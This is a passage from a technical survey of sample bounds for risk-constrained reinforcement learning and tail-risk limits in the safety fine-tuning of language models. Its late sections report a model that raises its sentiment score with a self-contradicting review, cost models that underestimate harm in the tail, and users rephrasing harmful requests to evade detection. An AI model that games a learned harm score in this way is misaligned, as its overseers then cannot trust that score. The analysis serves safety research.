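Suppose that 900 of 1,000 samples lead to a state with a violation probability of 0.05 and the other 100 to a state where it is 0.4. The ordinary average is 0.085. With 880 state-action pairs, m = 2 and ζ = 0.05, the set lets the probability of the worse state rise from 0.1 to about 0.163, which raises the average to 0.107. The set also includes distributions that assign up to about 1.7% probability to a state missing from the samples, which matters because a rare failure may not appear in them.

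With probability at least 1 − ζ, every true distribution lies in its confidence set, and the worst-case table is then at least as high as the true table for every policy. This follows by working backwards from the cut-off, because if it holds at one step, taking the worst distribution makes it hold at the step before. Since it holds for every policy at once, the learner may choose a policy after seeing the data. The error probability has to cover 880 state-action pairs in this example, rather than 10¹²³ policies. The learner can also reuse the same confidence sets at every step and budget level, because the budget changes by subtraction, which adds no uncertainty.

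### Upper and lower bounds on the number of samples

The algorithm estimates each policy's return from the observed frequencies and its violation probability from the worst-case table. Among the policies whose certified violation probability is low enough, it selects the one with the highest estimated return. If no policy qualifies, it reports the problem as unresolved.

Lu and Yi prove that, for a fixed m and up to logarithmic factors, the total number of samples needed is proportional to

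SA ( 1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²) )

With this many samples, the selected policy meets the original chance constraint with probability at least 1 − ζ. Its return is within ε of the best policy in the comparison class, which contains only policies whose rounded violation probability is at most δ − ρ. The margin ρ allows for estimation error. The lower bound on the number of samples has the same form, so no algorithm can succeed with substantially fewer on every such problem.

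The term with ε comes from estimating returns and also appears for ordinary MDPs. The term with ρ comes from distinguishing a policy just inside the violation limit from one just outside it. In the hardest problems, each step of a run fails with probability about 1 − γ, and a wrong action raises this by about (1 − γ)ρ. The number of samples needed to detect a small change in the probability of a rare event is about that probability divided by the square of the change, which gives 1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²).

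The reward term has two more factors of 1 / (1 − γ) than the safety term because a discounted return can be as large as 1 / (1 − γ), whereas a probability is at most 1. At γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100, and the two terms are equal when the accuracy in the return is 0.5 and the margin in the violation probability is 0.005. If the margin is reduced to 0.001, the safety term becomes 25 times the reward term.

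An earlier bound by Yi, Lu and Wu (2025) is proportional to S²A(1 − γ)⁻⁴(ε⁻² + ρ⁻²) in the same notation. With 176 states and γ = 0.85, the new reward term is about 1,200 times smaller and the new safety term about 52,000 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms. Part of this reduction comes from assuming that each state has few possible next states. The full upper bound also contains a factor of m, so it would again scale with S² if every state could follow every other.

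### The 14-bus test

Lu and Yi tested the method on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard small model of an electricity network. The agent controls a battery at one of the 14 connection points. Each of the 176 states combines the battery's charge, the time of day and the level of demand, and the agent has five charging and discharging actions. The cost measures overloading of the power lines. The total cost, discounted with γ = 0.85, may exceed 0.30 in at most 15% of runs.

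The algorithm chose among 145 simple rules, such as discharging when demand and charge are both high. Lu and Yi repeated the experiment 60 times at each sample size.

| Samples per state-action pair | Trials that return a policy | Trials that find the best rule |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,500 | 59 | 0 |
| 2,000 to 3,500 | 60 | 0 |
| 3,750 | 60 | 8 |
| 4,000 | 60 | 52 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 60 |

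Every returned policy met the true constraint. The best rule has a return of 4.46376, and finding it in every trial took 4.4 million simulated transitions in total.

The baseline limited the expected cost to 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, which guarantees the chance constraint by Markov's inequality. It could also choose between rules at random before each run. It returned no policy in any trial with up to 10,000 samples per pair. With a million samples per pair, its mean return was 4.45489, and its best possible return even with the true model is 4.45525. The chance constraint therefore allows a policy with a higher return, but only by about 0.2%.

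The difference was larger in a synthetic problem with eight decision states. With eight million samples per pair, the certificates gave a mean return of 4.39954, while a baseline with an expected-cost limit gave 3.90793. The best possible return among 256 policies was 4.40376.

The theorem assumes a planner that can find the best certified policy, but exact planning is NP-hard even with known transitions. Both experiments avoided this by checking every candidate policy. The theorem also covers only deterministic policies. In the synthetic problem, a numerical search over randomised policies found one with a return of 4.50970 at the permitted violation probability, about 2.4% above the best deterministic candidate.

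### Policy gradients with a final test

Lu and Yi's second algorithm doesn't estimate the transition probabilities and allows randomised policies. It applies policy gradients to a slightly tightened limit on the rounded violation probability, then tests the resulting policy on fresh trajectories. It accepts the policy if the observed violation rate plus ρ/2 is at most δ. For one constraint, the test takes 2 ln(2/ζ) / ρ² trajectories.

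In the synthetic problem, δ was 0.13 and ρ was 0.0035, so the test took 602,267 runs. The observed rate was 0.126168, and adding the margin of 0.00175 gave 0.127918, which is below δ, so the policy passed. The test needed so many runs because the policy was close to its limit. The formula also requires more runs than this case needs because it holds for any violation probability. A normal approximation at the observed rate would need roughly 140,000 runs for the same margin.

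The safety guarantee comes entirely from the final test. For the training phase, Lu and Yi prove only that the policy approximately satisfies the conditions for a constrained local optimum, on average and under strong assumptions that include a feasible starting policy. They don't prove that its return is close to optimal or that the policy will pass the test. After 168 million training trajectories, the accepted policy had a return of 4.29506, lower than that of the best deterministic candidate.

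### Learning to minimise CVaR

Without a simulator that can start in any state, a learner has to reach a state before sampling from it. Researchers usually measure the learner's progress by regret. For CVaR, regret is the gap between the current policy's CVaR and the best achievable CVaR, summed over K runs. Let y = 1 − α be the tail fraction, with total costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

*Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* gave an early regret bound for a broad class of risk measures. In 2023, Wang and colleagues proved that worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √(SAK / y). Their algorithm reached this rate only if the total cost had a continuous distribution with a density bounded away from zero. Otherwise, their bound was √(SAK) / y. The density condition excludes every finite MDP with fixed step costs, since its total cost can take only finitely many values.

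Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, removes the condition without changing the algorithm. The proof uses the algorithm's choice of the threshold ν, which minimises an optimistic estimate of ν + E[(J − ν)⁺] / y. At ν = 1 this expression equals 1, because no run costs more than 1. At the chosen ν, the estimated mean of the excess (J − ν)⁺ is therefore at most y. The excess lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is no greater than its mean, and the learner needs fewer runs when the variance is small.

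At α = 0.95, the leading term improves by a factor of about 4.5. But the full bound also contains terms proportional to 1/y, and the leading term dominates only after a very large number of runs. For 10 states, two actions, 10 steps and y = 0.05, Chen's condition requires about 1.6 billion runs, even without the logarithmic factors. The result also assumes that the learner knows the reward distributions.

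In *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) reduce CVaR and related objectives to ordinary reinforcement learning on the augmented state. This more general approach lets existing algorithms solve most of the problem. Their sharper bound for CVaR still needed the density condition.

### Nested CVaR

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Deng, Khan and Zou, 2025) and *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) both analyse nested CVaR, which applies CVaR again at every step. Both assume a simulator and study the same simple method, which estimates the transition probabilities and then solves the estimated problem. The table gives the number of samples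 needed to come within ε of the best policy, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Source | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | (1 − γy) SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ y ε²) | SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ y² ε²) |
| Mortensen and Talebi | SA / ((1 − γ)² y² ε²) | SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ y² ε²) |

Mortensen and Talebi's lower bound shows that the factor 1/y² is unavoidable, but it is weaker for long horizons. At γ = 0.9, it exceeds the earlier lower bound only when the tail fraction is below about 1%.

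The simulator matters a great deal for this criterion. A nested CVaR can depend mainly on states that a run reaches only after a bad outcome at every step, and a simulator lets the learner sample those states directly. Deng and colleagues quote a 2022 lower bound by Du and colleagues for learning without a simulator. The bound contains the factor 1/y raised to the power of the horizon minus one, which is about 5 × 10¹¹ for 10 steps and y = 0.05.

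Mortensen and Talebi also prove that no finite number of samples is enough, across all MDPs, to learn the worst outcome that has a positive probability, because that outcome may be too rare to appear in the data. They note that the same argument applies when the measure covers the whole run at once. Deng and colleagues give a bound for the worst outcome, SA divided by the smallest non-zero transition probability. The two results are consistent because this bound grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

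### Learning under a risk constraint

Few regret bounds cover a risk measure in the constraint. Ghosh and Moharrami (2025), in *Online Learning in Risk Sensitive constrained MDP*, maximise expected reward under a limit on entropic risk, which weights outcomes exponentially as Howard and Matheson did. They add a budget to the state and adjust a multiplier. Their bounds on regret and total constraint violation over K runs both grow in proportion to K^(3/4), so halving the bound on either average per run takes 16 times as many runs. They say this is the first result in which both averages shrink to zero. The bounds also contain a factor that grows exponentially with the length of a run and is about 485 million for 20 steps and a risk-aversion parameter of 1.

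Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, add a CVaR limit to Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses actions by simulating many possible futures. Their rule for selecting a branch combines its estimated reward with a penalty for estimated CVaR above the remaining budget. Their safety theorem applies when the estimated CVaR is within the limit. It states that the true CVaR then exceeds the limit by at most ε, with probability 1 − ζ, once each node has at least

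4 ln(2/ζ) / ((1 − α)²ε²)

visits, for a single constraint. At α = 0.95, ζ = 0.05 and ε = 1, this is about 5,900 visits.

The formula has no factor for the length of a run, although only the cost of a single step is limited to 1. Suppose a run of 100 steps has a 0.01 probability of costing 1 at every step, and otherwise costs nothing. Its CVaR is 20, but an estimate from 5,900 runs has a standard error of about 2.6, so it falls more than 1 below the true value about a third of the time. The theorem seems to hold only if total costs are scaled to between 0 and 1, or if the number of visits grows with the square of the run's length.

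Zhang and colleagues also prove that regret grows no faster than √(T ln T) over T simulations. A second version of their algorithm adds a safety margin to each CVaR estimate. The margin shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits, so the search is most conservative in states it has rarely visited.

### Percentiles over an uncertain model

The percentile criterion of Delage and Mannor (2010) applies when the designer can't collect more data. The designer uses the existing data to update a prior distribution over the transition probabilities, which gives a posterior distribution over models. Each policy's expected return depends on the model. The criterion selects the policy with the highest z such that its expected return is at least z with posterior probability 1 − δ.

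If the prior is sound, the true expected return is at least z with that probability. Choosing the policy after seeing the data doesn't weaken this guarantee, because the posterior is already conditioned on the data. But the guarantee applies only to the average over runs, and individual runs can still be much worse.

The problem is tractable when only the rewards are uncertain and they follow a joint normal distribution. The expected return is then also normal, and its percentile is its mean minus a multiple of its standard deviation. For δ below 0.5, this percentile is a concave function of the state-action frequencies, so standard software can find the maximum.

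Uncertain transition probabilities make the problem NP-hard in general. The usual approximation is a robust MDP, in which the designer builds a set of models that contains the true one with high probability and optimises the return under the worst model in the set. Dynamic programming can solve the robust MDP efficiently if the set is rectangular, meaning that it restricts the transition probabilities of each state-action pair separately. Lu and Yi's confidence sets are also rectangular.

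Such sets can be much larger than necessary. Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024) show this in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* with a single random transition. Two of its outcomes earn 0.25 and the third loses 1. The posterior is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1, so the loss has an average probability of about 5%. At δ = 0.2, a standard set gives a guaranteed return of 0.025, while they calculate the percentile as 0.17. An exact calculation gives 0.153, which is still well above the guaranteed return. The standard set is larger than necessary because it limits errors in every direction, including shifts of probability between the two equally good outcomes.

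For each state and action, Lobo and colleagues' algorithm draws models from the posterior, computes the value of the action under each, and takes the percentile of those values, without building a set. Repeating this step converges to a unique solution, and the method optimises a lower bound on the original percentile. They show that the sets it implies don't grow with the number of states, unlike the standard ones.

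More data removes uncertainty about the model but not the randomness of outcomes. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) uses a constraint that applies a risk measure, such as CVaR, across possible models to the expected cost under each. If the designer knows the cost probabilities of policy C from the first section exactly, this constraint limits only its mean cost of 4.96, although the CVaR of its cost over runs is 80.2.

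Lu and Yi's certificates cover both kinds of uncertainty. They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − ζ over the samples, the selected policy exceeds its cost limit in at most a fraction δ of runs.

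## Tail-risk limits in the training of language models

Most of the guarantees in the previous section assume known costs. When the run is a language model's answer, nobody can write a formula for its harm, so researchers train a second model to score the harm. The rest of the framework carries over almost unchanged.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning as a reinforcement learning problem in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. A run starts with a prompt drawn from a dataset. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). The current state and the action determine the next state, so the randomness comes only from the prompt and the model's sampling. The response is scored once, when it is complete. Since the final state contains the whole text, the policy needs no separate record of the cost so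 far.

### A limit on average harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains one reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then trains the language model to earn a high reward. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model helps to preserve the quality of the text. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train two scoring models, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. If C(x, y) is the cost of response y to prompt x, the cost model predicts that people will judge y more harmful than y′ with probability

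1 / (1 + exp(C(x, y′) − C(x, y)))

Comparisons between responses determine only the differences between their costs, so the costs would fit equally well with a constant added to all of them. Dai and colleagues therefore also ask people to label each response as harmful or harmless. An extra term in the training loss pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless responses below it, so that zero is a meaningful limit.

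"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" aims for every response to have a cost of at most zero. Because this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, it uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average cost over prompts and responses instead. Alpaca-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, went through three rounds of data collection and training, and human evaluators found the resulting model both more helpful and less harmful.

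A limit on the average cost allows a few very harmful responses. Suppose 95% of a model's responses have a cost of −2 and 5% have a cost of 30. The average is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero, but the CVaR at α = 0.95 is 30. If the cost of the harmless responses falls to −3, the cost of the harmful ones can rise to 57 without breaking the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation". Markov's inequality can't be used to bound the probability of a high cost from the average, because these costs can be negative.

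### Stochastic dominance and spectral risk

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's whole cost distribution with that of a reference model, the model before RLHF. One cost is stochastically smaller than another if it is no higher at any percentile, a relation called first-order stochastic dominance. A model with stochastically smaller costs than the reference meets every chance constraint that the reference meets.

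A spectral risk measure is a weighted average of all the percentiles:

ρ(J) = ∫ w(q) VaR(J; level q) dq, for q from 0 to 1

The weights w(q) average 1 and never decrease as q rises. Equal weights give the mean, and weights of zero below α and 1 / (1 − α) above it give CVaR. VaR is not a spectral risk measure because it puts all its weight on one percentile and none on the worse ones.

Their method, risk-sensitive alignment via dominance (RAD), imposes the constraint

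∫ w(q) (reference VaR at q − new VaR at q)⁺ dq ≥ κ

The left-hand side includes only the percentiles at which the new model is better, so the constraint does not enforce dominance. Suppose the reference always costs 0, while the new model costs −20 in 90% of responses and 100 in the rest. With equal weights the left-hand side is 18, which satisfies κ = 10, although the worst tenth of responses is far more harmful. CVaR weights at α = 0.9 would reject this model, but a model that improved some responses within the worst tenth and worsened others could still pass. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues prove that the spectral risk falls by at least κ if no percentile gets worse. They add that the amount by which percentiles get worse typically approaches zero late in training.

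The training rule gives each response a bonus for every percentile that its cost does not exceed. Like the percentile gradient of Li and colleagues, it leaves out the density of the cost. This is harmless for a single percentile, but across many percentiles it gives too little weight to a thin tail, where the density is low. The bonus is also close to zero at percentiles where the new model is already worse than the reference, because those percentiles do not count toward the constraint.

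The RAD experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B on *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset with separate human judgements of helpfulness and harm, using three random seeds per method. The cost model classified responses as safe or unsafe. GPT-4o-mini then compared each RAD model with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

| Method | Safe responses | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: more harmful |
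|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, VaR | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

The version with CVaR weights had a lower CVaR than Safe RLHF but a higher average cost, and its answers had a lower win rate under the reward model. Exponential weights, which rise steadily towards the worst percentiles, kept helpfulness about the same as Safe RLHF's. The benefit seems to come from weighting the tail, since equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF.

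### Testing the trained model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the limit on the average and add a statistical guarantee. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains a candidate under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which requires the mean cost plus a multiple K of its standard deviation to stay within the limit. It then runs the candidate on n held-out prompts and accepts it only if

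sample mean + t × (sample standard deviation) / √n ≤ limit

where t comes from Student's t distribution. If the test fails, the method returns no model. When the sample mean is normally distributed, the probability of returning a model whose true average exceeds the limit is at most a chosen ζ.

The training constraint resembles Cantelli's condition, but Cantelli's multiplier depends only on the allowed violation probability, while K shrinks as the batches and the test set grow. HC-RLHF therefore protects against misjudging the average but not against a bad tail. For example, the earlier model with 5% harmful answers has a standard deviation of 7.0, but with 4,000 test prompts and ζ = 0.1, the margin is only 0.14. A typical sample then gives a bound of −0.26, and the model passes.

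Rare, extreme costs can also make the normal approximation inaccurate. Suppose the cost is 1,000 with probability 0.0002 and otherwise −0.1. The true average is 0.1, above a limit of zero, but the model passes on the 45% of test sets of 4,000 costs that contain no extreme cost. For bounded costs, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues offer a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which doesn't need the approximation.

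In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and a target failure rate of at most 10% (ζ = 0.1), HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. The failure rate is therefore below 9.5% with 95% confidence, only just within the target. Every candidate model passed the held-out test, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. In single trials with Llama-3.2-3B, both HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF met average-cost limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46 times and more harmful 29 times.

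### Training on the worst responses

Chaudhary and colleagues minimise risk instead of limiting it. Their method, risk-averse RLHF, discards more of the better responses in each batch as training proceeds, an adaptation of Greenberg and colleagues' gradually tightening risk level. They tested it with GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J, which had to complete film reviews positively and continue toxic text without toxicity. With GPT-2, the method outperformed ordinary RLHF on film reviews and on one of the toxicity datasets, most clearly for the most negative or toxic prompts.

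A model trained this way has a fixed tail fraction. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the tail fraction an input, so a user can change it after training. They compute the CVaR over possible responses to each prompt and average it over prompts. A separate network predicts the threshold in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula from the prompt and the tail fraction. This pools information across similar prompts, which helps because a few responses to one prompt provide little evidence about its tail.

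The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters. It was trained at tail fractions from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.2 and tested at the values in between. On a harm benchmark at a tail fraction of 0.2, it had a CVaR score of 8.54 (higher is safer). A model trained by risk-averse RLHF for that fraction alone scored 8.58, and the original model scored −2.83.

But the experiment doesn't establish that an adjustable level is useful for limiting harm. A fixed model trained at a tail fraction of 0.1 scored within 0.1 of the separately trained models at all four test levels, a smaller difference than the variation between training runs. The adjustable level made a larger difference for film reviews. At a tail fraction of 0.8, the adjustable model scored 0.90 and the fixed one 0.79, but both scores had standard deviations of at least 0.2.

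### A chance constraint on safety examples

Fine-tuning a model on a new task can weaken its earlier safety training. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) uses a chance constraint to prevent this in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce given answers. Each safety example pairs a prompt with a safe response, and Δ is the fall in that response's log-probability since the start of fine-tuning. The constraint allows Δ to exceed a threshold τ in at most a fraction δ of examples.

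Counting violations gives no useful gradient, so they replace the count with a ramp:

average of max(1 + b(Δ − τ), 0) ≤ δ

This is the CVaR condition from the section on simpler constraints, with the threshold fixed at ν = τ − 1/b, so it guarantees the original limit. The main experiments use τ = 0.1, b = 10 and δ = 0.05, which makes ν zero and limits the average of Δ⁺ to 0.005. Entesari and Fazlyab criticise limits on averages, and with these values they impose one themselves, although in theirs gains on some examples cannot offset losses on others.

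When an ordinary training step would raise the left-hand side too quickly, their method makes the smallest correction that prevents it. In the main tests, half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. A separate classifier then scored responses to 700 harmful prompts. These are the results for Qwen-3.5-4B:

| Model | Harmful responses, sentiment task | Accuracy | Harmful responses, maths task | Accuracy |
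|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning on the task | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| Fine-tuned without protection | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned with the constraint | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The constraint prevented the increase in harm, but it also prevented most of the learning on the maths task. It limits only how much more harmful the model becomes than the starting model, which already gave harmful responses to 35% of the prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 79%.

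Changing δ from 0.01 to 0.2 had almost no effect on the share of harmful responses, which stayed between 30% and 32%. One likely reason is that the constraint applies to the probability the model assigns to fixed safe responses, not to the responses it writes. Each update also uses only ten safety examples, so a single violation makes the violation rate 10%.

### Prompts, responses and scores

The measured cost of an answer depends on the prompt, the sampled response, and the cost model's error. A risk limit can cover the variation from prompts and responses together or separately. Averaging CVaR across prompts can hide a few prompts that always lead to harm, as averaging over room layouts did in the section on neural networks.

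| Method | Variation between prompts | Variation between sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | average only | average only |
| HC-RLHF | average only, with a statistical test | average only, with a statistical test |
| RAD with CVaR weights | tail, combined with responses | tail, combined with prompts |
| Risk-averse RLHF | tail, combined with responses | tail, combined with prompts |
| Risk-conditioned RLHF | average only | tail for each prompt |
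| Chance-constrained fine-tuning | share of fixed examples | not covered |

HC-RLHF's test also accounts for sampling error in the test data, but its guarantee assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues note that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. None of the six methods limits the error of a learned cost model. Chance-constrained fine-tuning uses no such model, but it relies on its safety examples to represent harm.

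### When the harm score is wrong

A cost model learns mostly from typical responses, so its errors may be largest on the unusual ones in the tail. A limit on the tail is also more sensitive to errors than a limit on the average. Suppose true harm has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the cost model's score adds an independent error with the same distribution. The average score is still correct, but the CVaR at α = 0.95 rises from 2.06 to 2.92. The responses with the worst 5% of scores have an average true harm of only 1.46, so half of their apparent harm is error. Training against these scores would make the model more cautious than necessary.

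Missed harm is more dangerous. Because CVaR is coherent,

CVaR(harm) ≤ CVaR(score) + CVaR(harm − score)

If the worst 5% of a cost model's underestimates of harm average 3, a limit of 2 on its score guarantees only a limit of 5 on the harm. Testing more prompts doesn't help if the same cost model scores the responses. People must judge many unusual responses to find the underestimates.

The cost model's zero point can also be wrong. Both papers led by Chittepu train the cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Dai and colleagues use to set its zero point. A constant error cancels when RAD compares a model with its reference, but it directly shifts the limit in HC-RLHF.

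The penalty for drifting from the starting model is a partial safeguard. It keeps most responses similar to those the cost model learned from, but it is itself an average. If training raises the probability of some kind of response from 0.0001 to 0.01, the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the penalty uses is only about 0.04. With the coefficient of 0.1 from the RAD experiments, the penalty is about 0.004 units of reward.

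A score can improve without the text making sense. In an example from Chaudhary and colleagues, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and their model continues by praising the acting and promising to watch the film again. The sentiment score is 0.69, compared with −1.50 for ordinary RLHF, but the review contradicts itself.

Independent judges provide some evidence that the gains are real. On HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini preferred most of the tail-weighted RAD models to Safe RLHF, though for CVaR weights the margin was smaller than the variation between seeds. Liu and colleagues used the language model Gemma 4 as a judge. At a tail fraction of 0.2 on the harm benchmark, it preferred the separately trained model to the adjustable one in 56% of comparisons, a modest difference that was not apparent from their nearly equal CVaR scores. Both checks count wins without measuring their size,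 so a catastrophic answer counts the same as a slightly worse one.

Entesari and Fazlyab measured the tail more independently, because they tested with a classifier that played no part in fine-tuning. The 99th percentile of its harm probability was 0.961 before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on the sentiment task, it was 0.992 without protection and 0.947 with the constraint. This classifier is also a learned model, so it may miss harm too. Liu and colleagues suggest asking people to score several responses to each prompt and averaging the worst scores, but they leave this to future work.
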